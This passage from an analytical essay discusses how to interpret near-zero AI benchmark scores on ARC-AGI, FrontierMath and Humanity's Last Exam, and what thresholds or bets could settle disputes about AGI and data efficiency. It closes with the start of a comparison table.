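Chollet had expected a leading model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it, according to a copy of his post in a Hacker News discussion started by the commenter intenex. He wrote that Astra's progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated". Pixel Magazine reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI. One reader asked whether six months was much different from twelve. The condition about targeting matters more, because the speed could partly reflect how hard OpenAI worked on this kind of game.

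Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also thought the advance was probably genuine. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said the key question was how robust the new ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Astra had built symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of the objects and rules in a game. Marcus felt vindicated by this because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models.

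On that view, Astra is progress in the fourth sense, but the progress came from an idea that critics of language models had championed. There is little evidence that the idea was responsible. ARC Prize describes the symbols as shorthand that Astra wrote in its own notes, which an ordinary language model could do. Marcus acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the system works.

Others thought the critics were refusing to concede. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang had defined nothing, but accused Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. It said he had helped write a definition of AGI and then switched to ten tasks from a bet, some of which seem to require superintelligence.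 The ten tasks may be too demanding a test of AGI, but Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on them at the end of 2024, so Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra.

Bouchard has made no known public response to the September results. In the May 2025 post about o3, Bouchard wrote that ARC-AGI-2, and later ARC-AGI-3, could serve as "a clear reminder" that leading models are not close to AGI and still struggle with problems that people find easy. Neither test can serve that purpose now, but Bouchard could still argue that the models are far from AGI on other grounds, such as their need for data or their inability to keep learning.

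## How much a score near zero tells us

In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and about a year later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. It can be wrong to round such scores down to zero and conclude that the models lack the ability, or to conclude from them that the models have started to acquire it. A low score is an imprecise measurement, and a test can also fail to show part of what a model can do.

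### Whether the score differs from zero

The right baseline for a score is what guessing would achieve, which is not always zero. Guessing on a test with four options per question gets about 25%, so a score of 27% may reflect no ability. Guessing almost never produces a correct ARC grid, because every cell has to be right, so even one solved puzzle is evidence of more than luck.

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games are less clear-cut, since a player can pass an early level without understanding it. ARC Prize found an example in the records of Claude Opus 4.7 playing the game ka59. The model finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, and the level was forgiving enough for this to work. It failed the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, so its 2% on the game came from a level it had not understood.

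A test is also only a sample of the tasks its designers could have set. Suppose a model would solve a fraction p of all such tasks. The probability that it fails every one of n tasks chosen at random is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a score of zero:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Four of the five models tested at launch solved none of the 68 open mathematical problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Each model's true success rate on such problems could still have been as high as 4%.

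ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives 120 as the number of tasks in a contest evaluation. A model that solved 4 of them would score 3.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.3% to 8.3%, so its true success rate could be less than half its score or more than twice as high. The Wilson interval is more accurate for small counts than one based on the usual standard error formula, √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of tasks. That formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points here and a 95% interval of 0.1% to 6.5%, but it works badly near zero and implies no uncertainty at all for a model that solves nothing.

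Small differences between low scores mean even less. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on the hardest part of FrontierMath by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions on FrontierMath Erdős are not much stronger evidence that it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally good and two successes were split between them at random, Astra would get both about a quarter of the time.

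Repeating the test on the same problems can show whether a success was a fluke. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, though some of these attempts had larger budgets. It solved three other problems in only some attempts. A score of 3% can mean a 3% chance of solving each problem or near-certain success on 3% of them, and Astra's was much closer to the second.

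### How scoring can hide ability

Many tests give credit only for a complete answer. If a task takes 50 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent, then the chance of success is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power of 50.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task | Length of task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
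| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% reliability per step has halved its error rate, but it still scores almost nothing on this test. Improving from 90% to 99% raises the score from 0.5% to about 60%. The last column follows *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which argues that small gains in reliability can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. It also notes that real models are not equally reliable at every step and sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the table is only a rough guide.

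*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this argument prominent in AI. Researchers had described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly seemed to have. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the scoring created these jumps. They gave four GPT-3 models of different sizes arithmetic problems, such as adding two four-digit numbers. The ability seemed to appear abruptly when they required the whole answer to be right, but performance improved steadily with size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers.

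They then wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on the strict measure, which the original tests had been too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a strict enough measure.

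Later work suggests that this explains many sudden jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during pre-training. The probability they gave to the right answer began to rise only once their loss fell below a certain level, so a continuous measure did not remove the jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their results on addition problems fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error.

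The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their results would not reach the formula's threshold, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

A row of zeros could therefore reflect either steady hidden improvement or no improvement at all. Telling which requires examining the attempts themselves, as ARC Prize did for several games. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan and scored 0%. In ar25, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect correctly but then kept switching to theories based on Tetris, Pong and other familiar games. ARC-AGI-3 gives no credit for such partial understanding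 until a player finishes a level.

Faulty tests can hide ability too. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to check six physics benchmarks. On one of them, PRISM-Physics, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 7.5% to 84.8% after corrections. The physicists discarded 26 of the 100 questions as flawed, but removing them could have raised the score only to about 10%, even if the model had failed all 26. Most of the rise must have come from changes in grading. On another benchmark, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

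Technical limits can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, in a run where connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI scored those problems without retrying them, which usually meant marking them wrong. In November it raised every model's token limit per problem tenfold, after noticing that models were increasingly running out.

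### Updating on a small score

Bayes's rule shows how far a low score should change someone's mind. It starts from the odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Consider two explanations for the few points that language models first earned on ARC-AGI-3.

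- Stored skill: models earn points only where a game resembles something in their training, and this can never take them much above 2%.
- Growing generalisation: models have a weak ability to work out unfamiliar games, and it improves from one generation to the next.

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and GPT-5.5 then scores 0.43%. The probability of a score below 1% is, say, 90% if the explanation is stored skill. It is, say, 70% if the explanation is growing generalisation, because a weak ability would rarely get a model past the early levels. The likelihood ratio is 9 to 7, so the probability of stored skill rises only from 50% to 56%.

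Both explanations predict a score this low, so it barely helps us tell them apart. An average of 0.43% over the 55 semi-private games adds up to about a quarter of one perfectly played game. If every game had five levels, that would be three or four opening levels.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the same harness, equivalent to more than four perfectly played games. If stored skill cannot take a model much above 2%, a score this high should be very improbable, say 3%, which allows for some error about where the ceiling lies. If generalisation is growing, many scores are possible, and a rise of this size might have a probability of 30%. The likelihood ratio has reversed and is now 10 to 1 in favour of growing generalisation.

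| Evidence so far | Stored skill | Growing generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A score of 0.43% | 56% | 44% |
| A later score of 7.8% | 11% | 89% |

A sceptic who began 90% sure of stored skill would rise to 92% after the score of 0.43%, then fall to 54%. That is a large change of mind, but this person could still reasonably lean slightly toward the original view.

The 3% is the most questionable number, because a company can train a model on similar games, which gives it more stored skill and raises the ceiling. If allowing for such training makes a score of 7.8% five times as probable under stored skill, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the probability of growing generalisation ends at 61% instead of 89%. The rise is strong evidence against a fixed ceiling, but much weaker evidence about what raised the scores.

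Individual models do have ceilings. Epoch AI concluded from its repeated runs on FrontierMath that the models of 2025 could solve less than 70% of the problems, however often they tried. That ceiling did not apply to later models. According to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 was scoring 87% on the main part of a corrected version of the test by June 2026.

### Tests that began near zero

Five well-known tests have gone from very low scores to high ones.

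| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0%, 2020 | 75.7%, December 2024 | More than 4 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 | 90.4%, July 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6%, July 2025 | 98%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, January 2025 | 74.2%, November 2026 | 22 months |

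On ARC-AGI-1, language models took four years to gain their first 5 points and less than a year to gain the next 70. A linear extrapolation from the scores up to 2024 would have implied decades of slow progress.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. The best model at its release, o4-mini, scored 6.25%, or 3 of the 48 private problems, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder reports 19% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems then left.

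Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision of the test that corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Digital Applied (2026) concludes that the errors had been penalising correct answers. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 problems on the old version. If it had also solved every corrected problem and lost none of its 18 to the removals, it would have scored 73% on the new version. So the corrections could account for much of the rise between March and June, but not for Astra's near-perfect score.

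OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign of one. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI withheld, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic fields. Its creators, Phan and colleagues (2025), reported a best score of 8%. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 53.1%, and AI Stats, a site that tracks such results, lists a high of 64.7% in April. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The later models could use tools, so the comparison with 2025 is less exact.

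Flawed questions have probably held these scores down as well. When Ansari and colleagues reviewed the exam's 202 physics questions, they kept only 116. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this is weaker evidence than the result on PRISM-Physics, because dropping 86 questions that the model had failed would have produced the whole rise.

### Tests that stayed low

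Famous cases are a biased sample, because a test attracts attention when models master it. A test's designers also affect where the scores begin. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, described it as a test "designed so that AI gets zero today", like the earlier ARC tests (quoted by extrasmall0 in *The Test Designed to Fail*). A near-zero score on tasks chosen because models fail them is not a fair measure of how models do on new tasks in general.

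A proper answer would need a list of every test on which models once scored near zero, including those that researchers later abandoned. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studies 60 language benchmarks and finds that 29 are highly saturated. But it took many of its benchmarks from AI companies' reports, and included only those that appeared in at least five, so it probably left out tests that companies stopped using because every model failed. It also counts a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart, even if those scores are low.

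*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a survey of vision and language tests, found that scores grew continuously on some tests, levelled off on others, and on others rose in a burst after a long flat period. A flat period is evidently a poor guide to later scores.

Strong models still do badly on some tests. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 85 images that a person has to keep looking back at, for example to trace one rope through a tangle. People averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 got 9 right and Claude Fable 5 only 3, although Fable 5 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. More reasoning barely helped. Agents that could write their own image-processing programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. The exam dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so it is too recent to count as a test on which scores have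 stayed near zero.

Older and smaller test results would be useful, but researchers seldom return to a benchmark that nobody can solve. FrontierMath Erdős is the obvious recent candidate for a test where scores stay low, but AI systems had solved a quarter of its problems within two months of its launch.

Many models also still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists a score of 0.42% for Meta's Muse Spark Open in October 2026. That is almost the same as GPT-5.5's result from the spring, which OpenAI's next two generations far surpassed. Nobody could have predicted that improvement from GPT-5.5's score alone, and Meta's next models may not improve as much.

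### Forecasts made while scores were tiny

In February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet forecast that the test would last about a year. In a post from that month, which a commenter quoted in the discussion started by intenex, he noted that leading models did very poorly with a minimal harness, but thought scores would rise fast if large companies targeted the test as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. About seven months later, Astra got a near-perfect score using its maker's memory features.

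Chollet correctly forecast the direction of progress but underestimated its speed. He based the forecast on what had happened with ARC-AGI-2 and on how companies were likely to behave, not on the near-zero scores. The forecast was also hard to refute because it depended on companies targeting the test. If the test had lasted three years, he could have said that they had not tried.

In October 2025, traders in a small play-money market on Manifold gave a 50% chance that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at the end of the year would be between 10% and 20%, a 28% chance that it would be between 20% and 30%, and only a 5% chance that it would be between 30% and 40%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% that November, within the range they thought most likely. The forecast held through December, but it would have been too low for late January, by which time GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31%.

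ARC Prize's failed prediction about action efficiency was a different kind of mistake, because it concerned how models would play rather than how soon they would finish the games. In all these cases, progress was at least as fast as expected. These forecasts are too few to establish a general tendency, especially since people are more likely to repeat a forecast after an impressive result.

### Rounding a small ability down to zero

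For some purposes, a score near zero can safely be treated as zero. A model that fails 97 puzzles out of 100 is useless to anyone who needs the puzzles solved. Low scores can also be good evidence that AGI has not arrived. Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on ARC-AGI-3, argued this in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* while the test was still unsolved.

Rounding low scores to zero is a mistake when the question is whether models are improving. A model that goes from 0.4% to 7.8% has improved a great deal, but someone who rounds both to zero, or calls both negligible, will see no change. tobycrisford wondered whether this was what Bouchard meant by "no progress". If so, the phrase hid what was in dispute. It also led to poor predictions, since o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 was the last score that anyone could reasonably round to zero.

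A small ability may not grow, and the ability behind an early score may not be the one that produced the later success. o3 may have solved its few ARC-AGI-2 puzzles because they happened to resemble something familiar, while later models learned a more general method or practised on thousands of similar puzzles. In that case, o3's 3% was not a "mustard seed" that grew into the later scores.

Gains in data efficiency are measured as multipliers instead of scores, and separate gains compound. Canon layers give only a 1.4-fold saving, but 30 savings of that size would together close the gap of about 25,000-fold between models and people. Treating one such saving as zero is fair only if few others are likely to follow or if they stop working when combined, and researchers have not yet established either.

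## Thresholds that could decide the question

To judge whether a gain is too small to matter, people need to know how large a gain would matter, and no one in the forum thread gave a figure. A threshold is a result that people agree beforehand to treat as settling a claim. The wider debate about AGI lacks one too. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. Progress on generalisation or data efficiency is a narrower topic than AGI, so a threshold for it should be easier to set.

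### What a fair threshold needs

People have to fix the threshold before they see the result, and it has to be definite enough for someone else to apply. Forrester met the first condition when it judged GPT-6 Astra by criteria it had written in August 2025. But its lowest grade of AGI only requires a system to work well within a specific domain under close supervision, which is an odd standard for general intelligence. Forrester also decided that Astra had "just barely" passed on self-learning. Another judge could have applied the same criteria and failed Astra, because the model loses what it learns when the session ends.

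A threshold should test one claim at a time, on tasks that developers haven't seen. It should also limit data, computing and human help, because a company with enough of all three could build a special system for each task. The agreed threshold also has to specify the harness, because the same model can pass or fail a task depending on how the harness is set up. In July 2026 no leading model had got past the first level of the game cd82 in ARC Prize's official harness, but OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with different memory settings.

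The successes that count towards a threshold should also come from a single system. AGI Society notes that OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from an internal model stronger than Astra. Astra only helped to check the proof, so the discovery should not count as one of Astra's abilities.

Finally, both sides have to accept the test. Otherwise the losing side will dispute the test instead of the claim.

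### The 85% line and human parity

ARC Prize's 85% threshold on ARC-AGI-2 meets several of these conditions. The foundation announced it in advance as the condition for a prize, the puzzles were secret, and entries ran offline with limited computing power. Faisal reports that all the winning programs are open source, so others can inspect them.

The rules did not limit training data or human ingenuity, however. Frieder's entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a ready-made language model with 176 billion weights. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices and concludes that there is "no silver bullet". Passing the threshold therefore shows that a system built around a language model can work out unfamiliar puzzle rules, but not that the model needed little data or did it without expert help.

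Matching humans in action efficiency is closer to being a threshold that sceptics chose, since ARC Prize had expected models to fall short of it. The number of moves measures how much experience of a game a player needs, so it also tests data efficiency, though only for learning in context. The result is less clear because ARC Prize changed the human baseline after the launch and Astra needed the Provider Adapter.

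A stricter version is still open. The ARC-AGI-3 contest requires entries to run offline on limited hardware, and its $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

### Scores for reasoning and memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model of human intelligence. The scale has support from both critics and builders of current AI, since the paper's co-authors include Gary Marcus, a critic, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

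| Ability | Maximum | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten abilities | 100 | 27 | 57 |

On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying only on learned habits, which is close to fluid intelligence. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know. It got half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and none for adaptation. The example test for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to infer an unstated sorting rule when told only "right" or "wrong". Astra's success in games with no instructions suggests that newer models would do better at adaptation, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the project still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

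The rise from 0 to 7 on a scale that a leading critic helped to design contradicts a literal claim of "no progress". But the scale is coarse, with adaptation worth a single point, and people assess the tasks by hand, so two assessors could disagree. The total can also mislead. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, yet a person who couldn't store memories would need constant care.

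In the memory tests, a model has to recall, for example, the plot of a film from last weekend or yesterday's grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues do not let it use outside tools to make up for a missing memory, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the model itself can do. But if a model with good notes behaved for years just like one with a memory, it would be hard to say what it lacked. Anyone using this score as a threshold needs to decide first whether notes count as memory, or report results both with and without them.

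The memory score could also test Bouchard's claim that continual learning requires basic research. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the missing points by what it would take to gain them: routine engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift like the Transformer. If routine engineering raised the memory score from 0 to 10, Bouchard would be wrong about continual learning, regardless of progress on the other five problems.

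### The first score on a new test

ARC-AGI-4 should appear in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test an "invention gap", using tasks that require models to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. A model's first score on such a test is attractive as a threshold because no company has had time to train its models for it.

First scores are seriously flawed as a measure because designers often choose tasks that models fail. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This selection produced the low scores that followed, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o. Low first scores on ARC-AGI-4 would show that its designers had found a weakness, but models could still have improved a great deal since the last test.

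Testing older models on the same day as newer ones would help. Suppose GPT-5 scored 1% on a new test and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15%. Neither could have been trained on it, so the difference would reflect something that carried over from other training. The designers would have to choose the tasks by trying them only on people, because removing those the newest model can solve would hide its advantage.

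The first score on ARC-AGI-4 will also be hard to compare with earlier results. A system could be very good at working out other people's rules but poor at inventing anything, so a low score would not count against the gains on ARC-AGI-3.

### A child's amount of language

Unlike these tests, BabyLM, a yearly research competition that began in 2023, limits how much text a model trains on. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence, and a harder track allows only 10 million.

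The organisers reported that the first round's winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The winners were variants of BERT, an older design that fills in missing words and does not write text. The competition scored them mainly on grammar and on language tasks for which they received extra training. So a model can do well on these tests without training on trillions of words, but the winners could not hold a conversation as a ten-year-old can.

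In the second round, in 2024, scores rose with the amount of computing that entrants used, so from 2025 the organisers capped the number of times a model could go through its text. A test meant to model how a child learns should have such a cap, but one meant to measure how much can be learned from 100 million words should allow unlimited passes.

BabyLM would be a better threshold for this dispute if it required more than grammar. A model trained on only as much language as a child encounters could be tested on conversation, reading and learning a new task from a prompt, and compared with ten-year-olds. The rules would have to ban training on text written by a larger model, because that text would pass on what the larger model had learned from trillions of words.

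mvakde suggests using the ARC puzzles themselves to test data efficiency. There are only about 1,000 puzzles to train on, and in mvakde's view they cover every concept that the evaluation puzzles need. For this purpose mvakde excludes language models and systems that rely on large numbers of machine-made puzzles. Under those rules even ARC-AGI-1 is far from saturated, with mvakde's own network at 44%. Reaching 85% would be an impressive feat of learning from little data, but it would concern coloured grids and not language.

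### Measuring the share of the gap

Data efficiency can also have a threshold that does not depend on any one competition. If people need G times less data than models, and a new method needs g times less than the old one, then:

share of the gap closed = log(g) / log(G)

A logarithmic scale suits the problem because separate savings multiply. Two independent fourfold savings make a 16-fold saving, and each counts as half of the total on that scale. The table shows the measure for multipliers from the training experiments, under three estimates of the gap.

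| Gain | Thousandfold gap | 25,000-fold gap | Millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (Canon layers) | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 3.75 times (five averaged models) | 19% | 13% | 10% |
| 12.9 times (q0, predicting text) | 37% | 25% | 19% |
| 16 times (q0, simple benchmarks) | 40% | 27% | 20% |

These percentages make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. A 16-fold gain closes 20% of a millionfold gap on a logarithmic scale, but the new method still needs 62,500 times as much data as a person. An ordinary percentage is even more misleading, because it would show that the method had eliminated 94% of the excess data.

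The measure also fails some simple checks. If removing spam cut the data needed tenfold, the measure would count 23% of a 25,000-fold gap as closed, even though the way the model learns hadn't changed. Making models larger can cut the data needed by at most about 8.5 times, which counts as 21% of the same gap, although extra size can never close the rest. In Bouchard's example, climbing a tree would count as a fifth of the progress needed to reach the Moon.

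Another weakness is that researchers measured the larger gains on 100 or 200 million tokens, whereas the gap is between people and models trained on trillions.

The measure is still useful if both methods train on the same text and researchers report the gain alongside the share. A natural threshold is halfway, where the gain equals the square root of the gap, and critics could define a "small" gain as anything below that. For a 25,000-fold gap, the threshold is about 158-fold, roughly ten times the largest gain in the table.

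### Why bets stall on wording

Offering a bet forces people to say what would prove them wrong. In the thread under *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Ben West proposed giving the same prompts to a video model from 2023 and one from 2025. Neutral judges, perhaps strangers in a coffee shop, would say which videos looked more realistic. Bouchard offered a $10 donation to charity on a different claim, with a deep learning expert acceptable to both judging whether typical LLMs had "non-trivially" made progress on learning from video without predicting pixels.

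West's proposal is about how good the videos look, while Bouchard's is about whether language models advanced one kind of research, so each could have won the bet they proposed. They went on to discuss what would count as progress on video but did not agree on a bet.

Bouchard's format could work for generalisation or data efficiency, but the judge would have to settle the whole disagreement by deciding what "non-trivially" means. Marcus and Chollet are both qualified to judge and might well disagree. Bettors could choose a panel in advance and give it written questions, such as whether a 13-fold reduction in training text is trivial.

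Much larger sums have also depended on a vaguely defined threshold. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that the term mattered to the company's contract with Microsoft. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but this did not make "most economically valuable work" any less vague.

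Precise bets have the opposite problem. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that at most one event on a list would happen before 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market, lists some of the events, including a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU and a training run costing $1 billion. Traders gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. The bet's terms are fairly easy to check, but an AI company could meet them by spending more money and using more text, without improving data efficiency.

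The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to "100k" that a project of his would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* judged the forecast false. A year later, language models were writing computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures, so an AI may well meet Taelin's definition now, though few people would call it an AGI for that reason alone.

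### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage made a bet on AGI criteria that is meant to combine precise tasks with human judgement. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Four are tasks for ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require professional skill, and the other four are at the limit of what people can do, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Even if AI systems can do the first six, Brundage needs two of the hardest four to win.

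Judges acceptable to both men will decide, using a guideline of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten entirely separate systems would not count.

Brundage pays $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if he does. To break even, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning and Marcus needs about 9%. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that forecast doesn't reflect any results from 2026.

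One task that bears directly on generalisation requires a system to learn the basics of "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 seems close to this, but those games are small and wait for the player to move. The judges would have to decide how wide a range of video games "almost any" covers.

Marcus and Brundage wrote these terms carefully but still had to revise them. They later specified that the biographies and obituaries in one task should match those in *The New York Times*. They also narrowed a task about turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. That task now involves 20 papers, requires success on all of them, and limits background reading, though they had not yet set the limit.

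When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces his post. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, an anonymous news summary, reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two of the tasks soon afterwards. The judges do not have to rule until after 2027.

### Poor proxies and arbitrary lines

Bouchard would object to most of these thresholds on principle, as premature attempts to replace a concept with a number. Taelin's definition of AGI is a good example of this mistake. Bouchard also points out that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus score well above 100 on IQ tests, yet nobody concludes that they are general intelligences.

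Optimising for a test makes it a worse proxy for generalisation. When Poetiq reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2, a critic complained that its method might not transfer to real applications. According to The Decoder, the company replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was meant for general use. The score alone could not show whether the critic's description or the company's was more informative.

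People can agree that passing a threshold would show improved generalisation even if they disagree about what generalisation is. Several different thresholds are safer than one, because a system that has only adapted to one format is unlikely to pass them all. Researchers can also vary the tasks, as Bouchard recommends, to see whether the system still succeeds after small changes.

Bouchard regards economic performance as a more robust test of AI than almost anything else, but admits that it cannot measure early progress. It would therefore be a poor test of the claim that there has been "no progress", because a model could generalise much better than its predecessor and still be too unreliable for most jobs.

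The other objection, that any line on a continuum is arbitrary, is true. A system does not change in kind between 84% and 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the score is too imprecise to distinguish the two. The private set has 120 puzzles, so a system that solves 102 of them scores 85%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 78% to 90%.

An arbitrary threshold can settle a disagreement if people set it before they know which side it will favour. The law sets a voting age, for example, even though people mature gradually. If the outcome would depend too much on the exact threshold, the two sides can agree on two. For instance, a gain in data efficiency below twofold could count for the critic and one above 100-fold for the defender, while anything in between would leave the question undecided. Both sides would then have to admit that the present evidence falls between the two thresholds.

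### Replacing a test and moving the goalposts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that progress is outpacing the tests built to measure it, and researchers have to replace a test once it is saturated. But if people use the new test to deny what the old one showed, they are changing the standard after models have met it.

ARC Prize has mostly avoided raising its threshold in response to models reaching it. It previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, while scores on ARC-AGI-2 were still low, so the new test was not a reaction to models mastering the old one. When Astra came close to a perfect score, ARC Prize accepted that the model "clears this bar".

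Forrester overstates the charge against Marcus. The ten tasks are older than *A Definition of AGI*, so he did not invent them to escape its scale. In a bet he offered Elon Musk, Marcus (2022) had already proposed five tasks and said an AGI would have to do at least three. Long before Astra, he did raise the bar to eight tasks out of ten, and the new list includes prize-winning books and Nobel-calibre discoveries that very few people could manage.

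Marcus can fairly use the ten tasks to argue that Astra is not an AGI, but they would not show that it generalises no better than earlier models. He seems unlikely to claim that they do, since he said the advance was probably genuine. Bouchard raised doubts about ARC-AGI-2 only after the scores had risen, which makes those doubts harder to defend.

### The candidates compared

| Threshold | Claim it tests | What passing would show | Status in December 2026 |
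|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on ARC-AGI-2, under contest rules | Language models cannot work out unfamiliar rules | Systems built on them can do so for static puzzles, perhaps with much practice | Passed by four teams |
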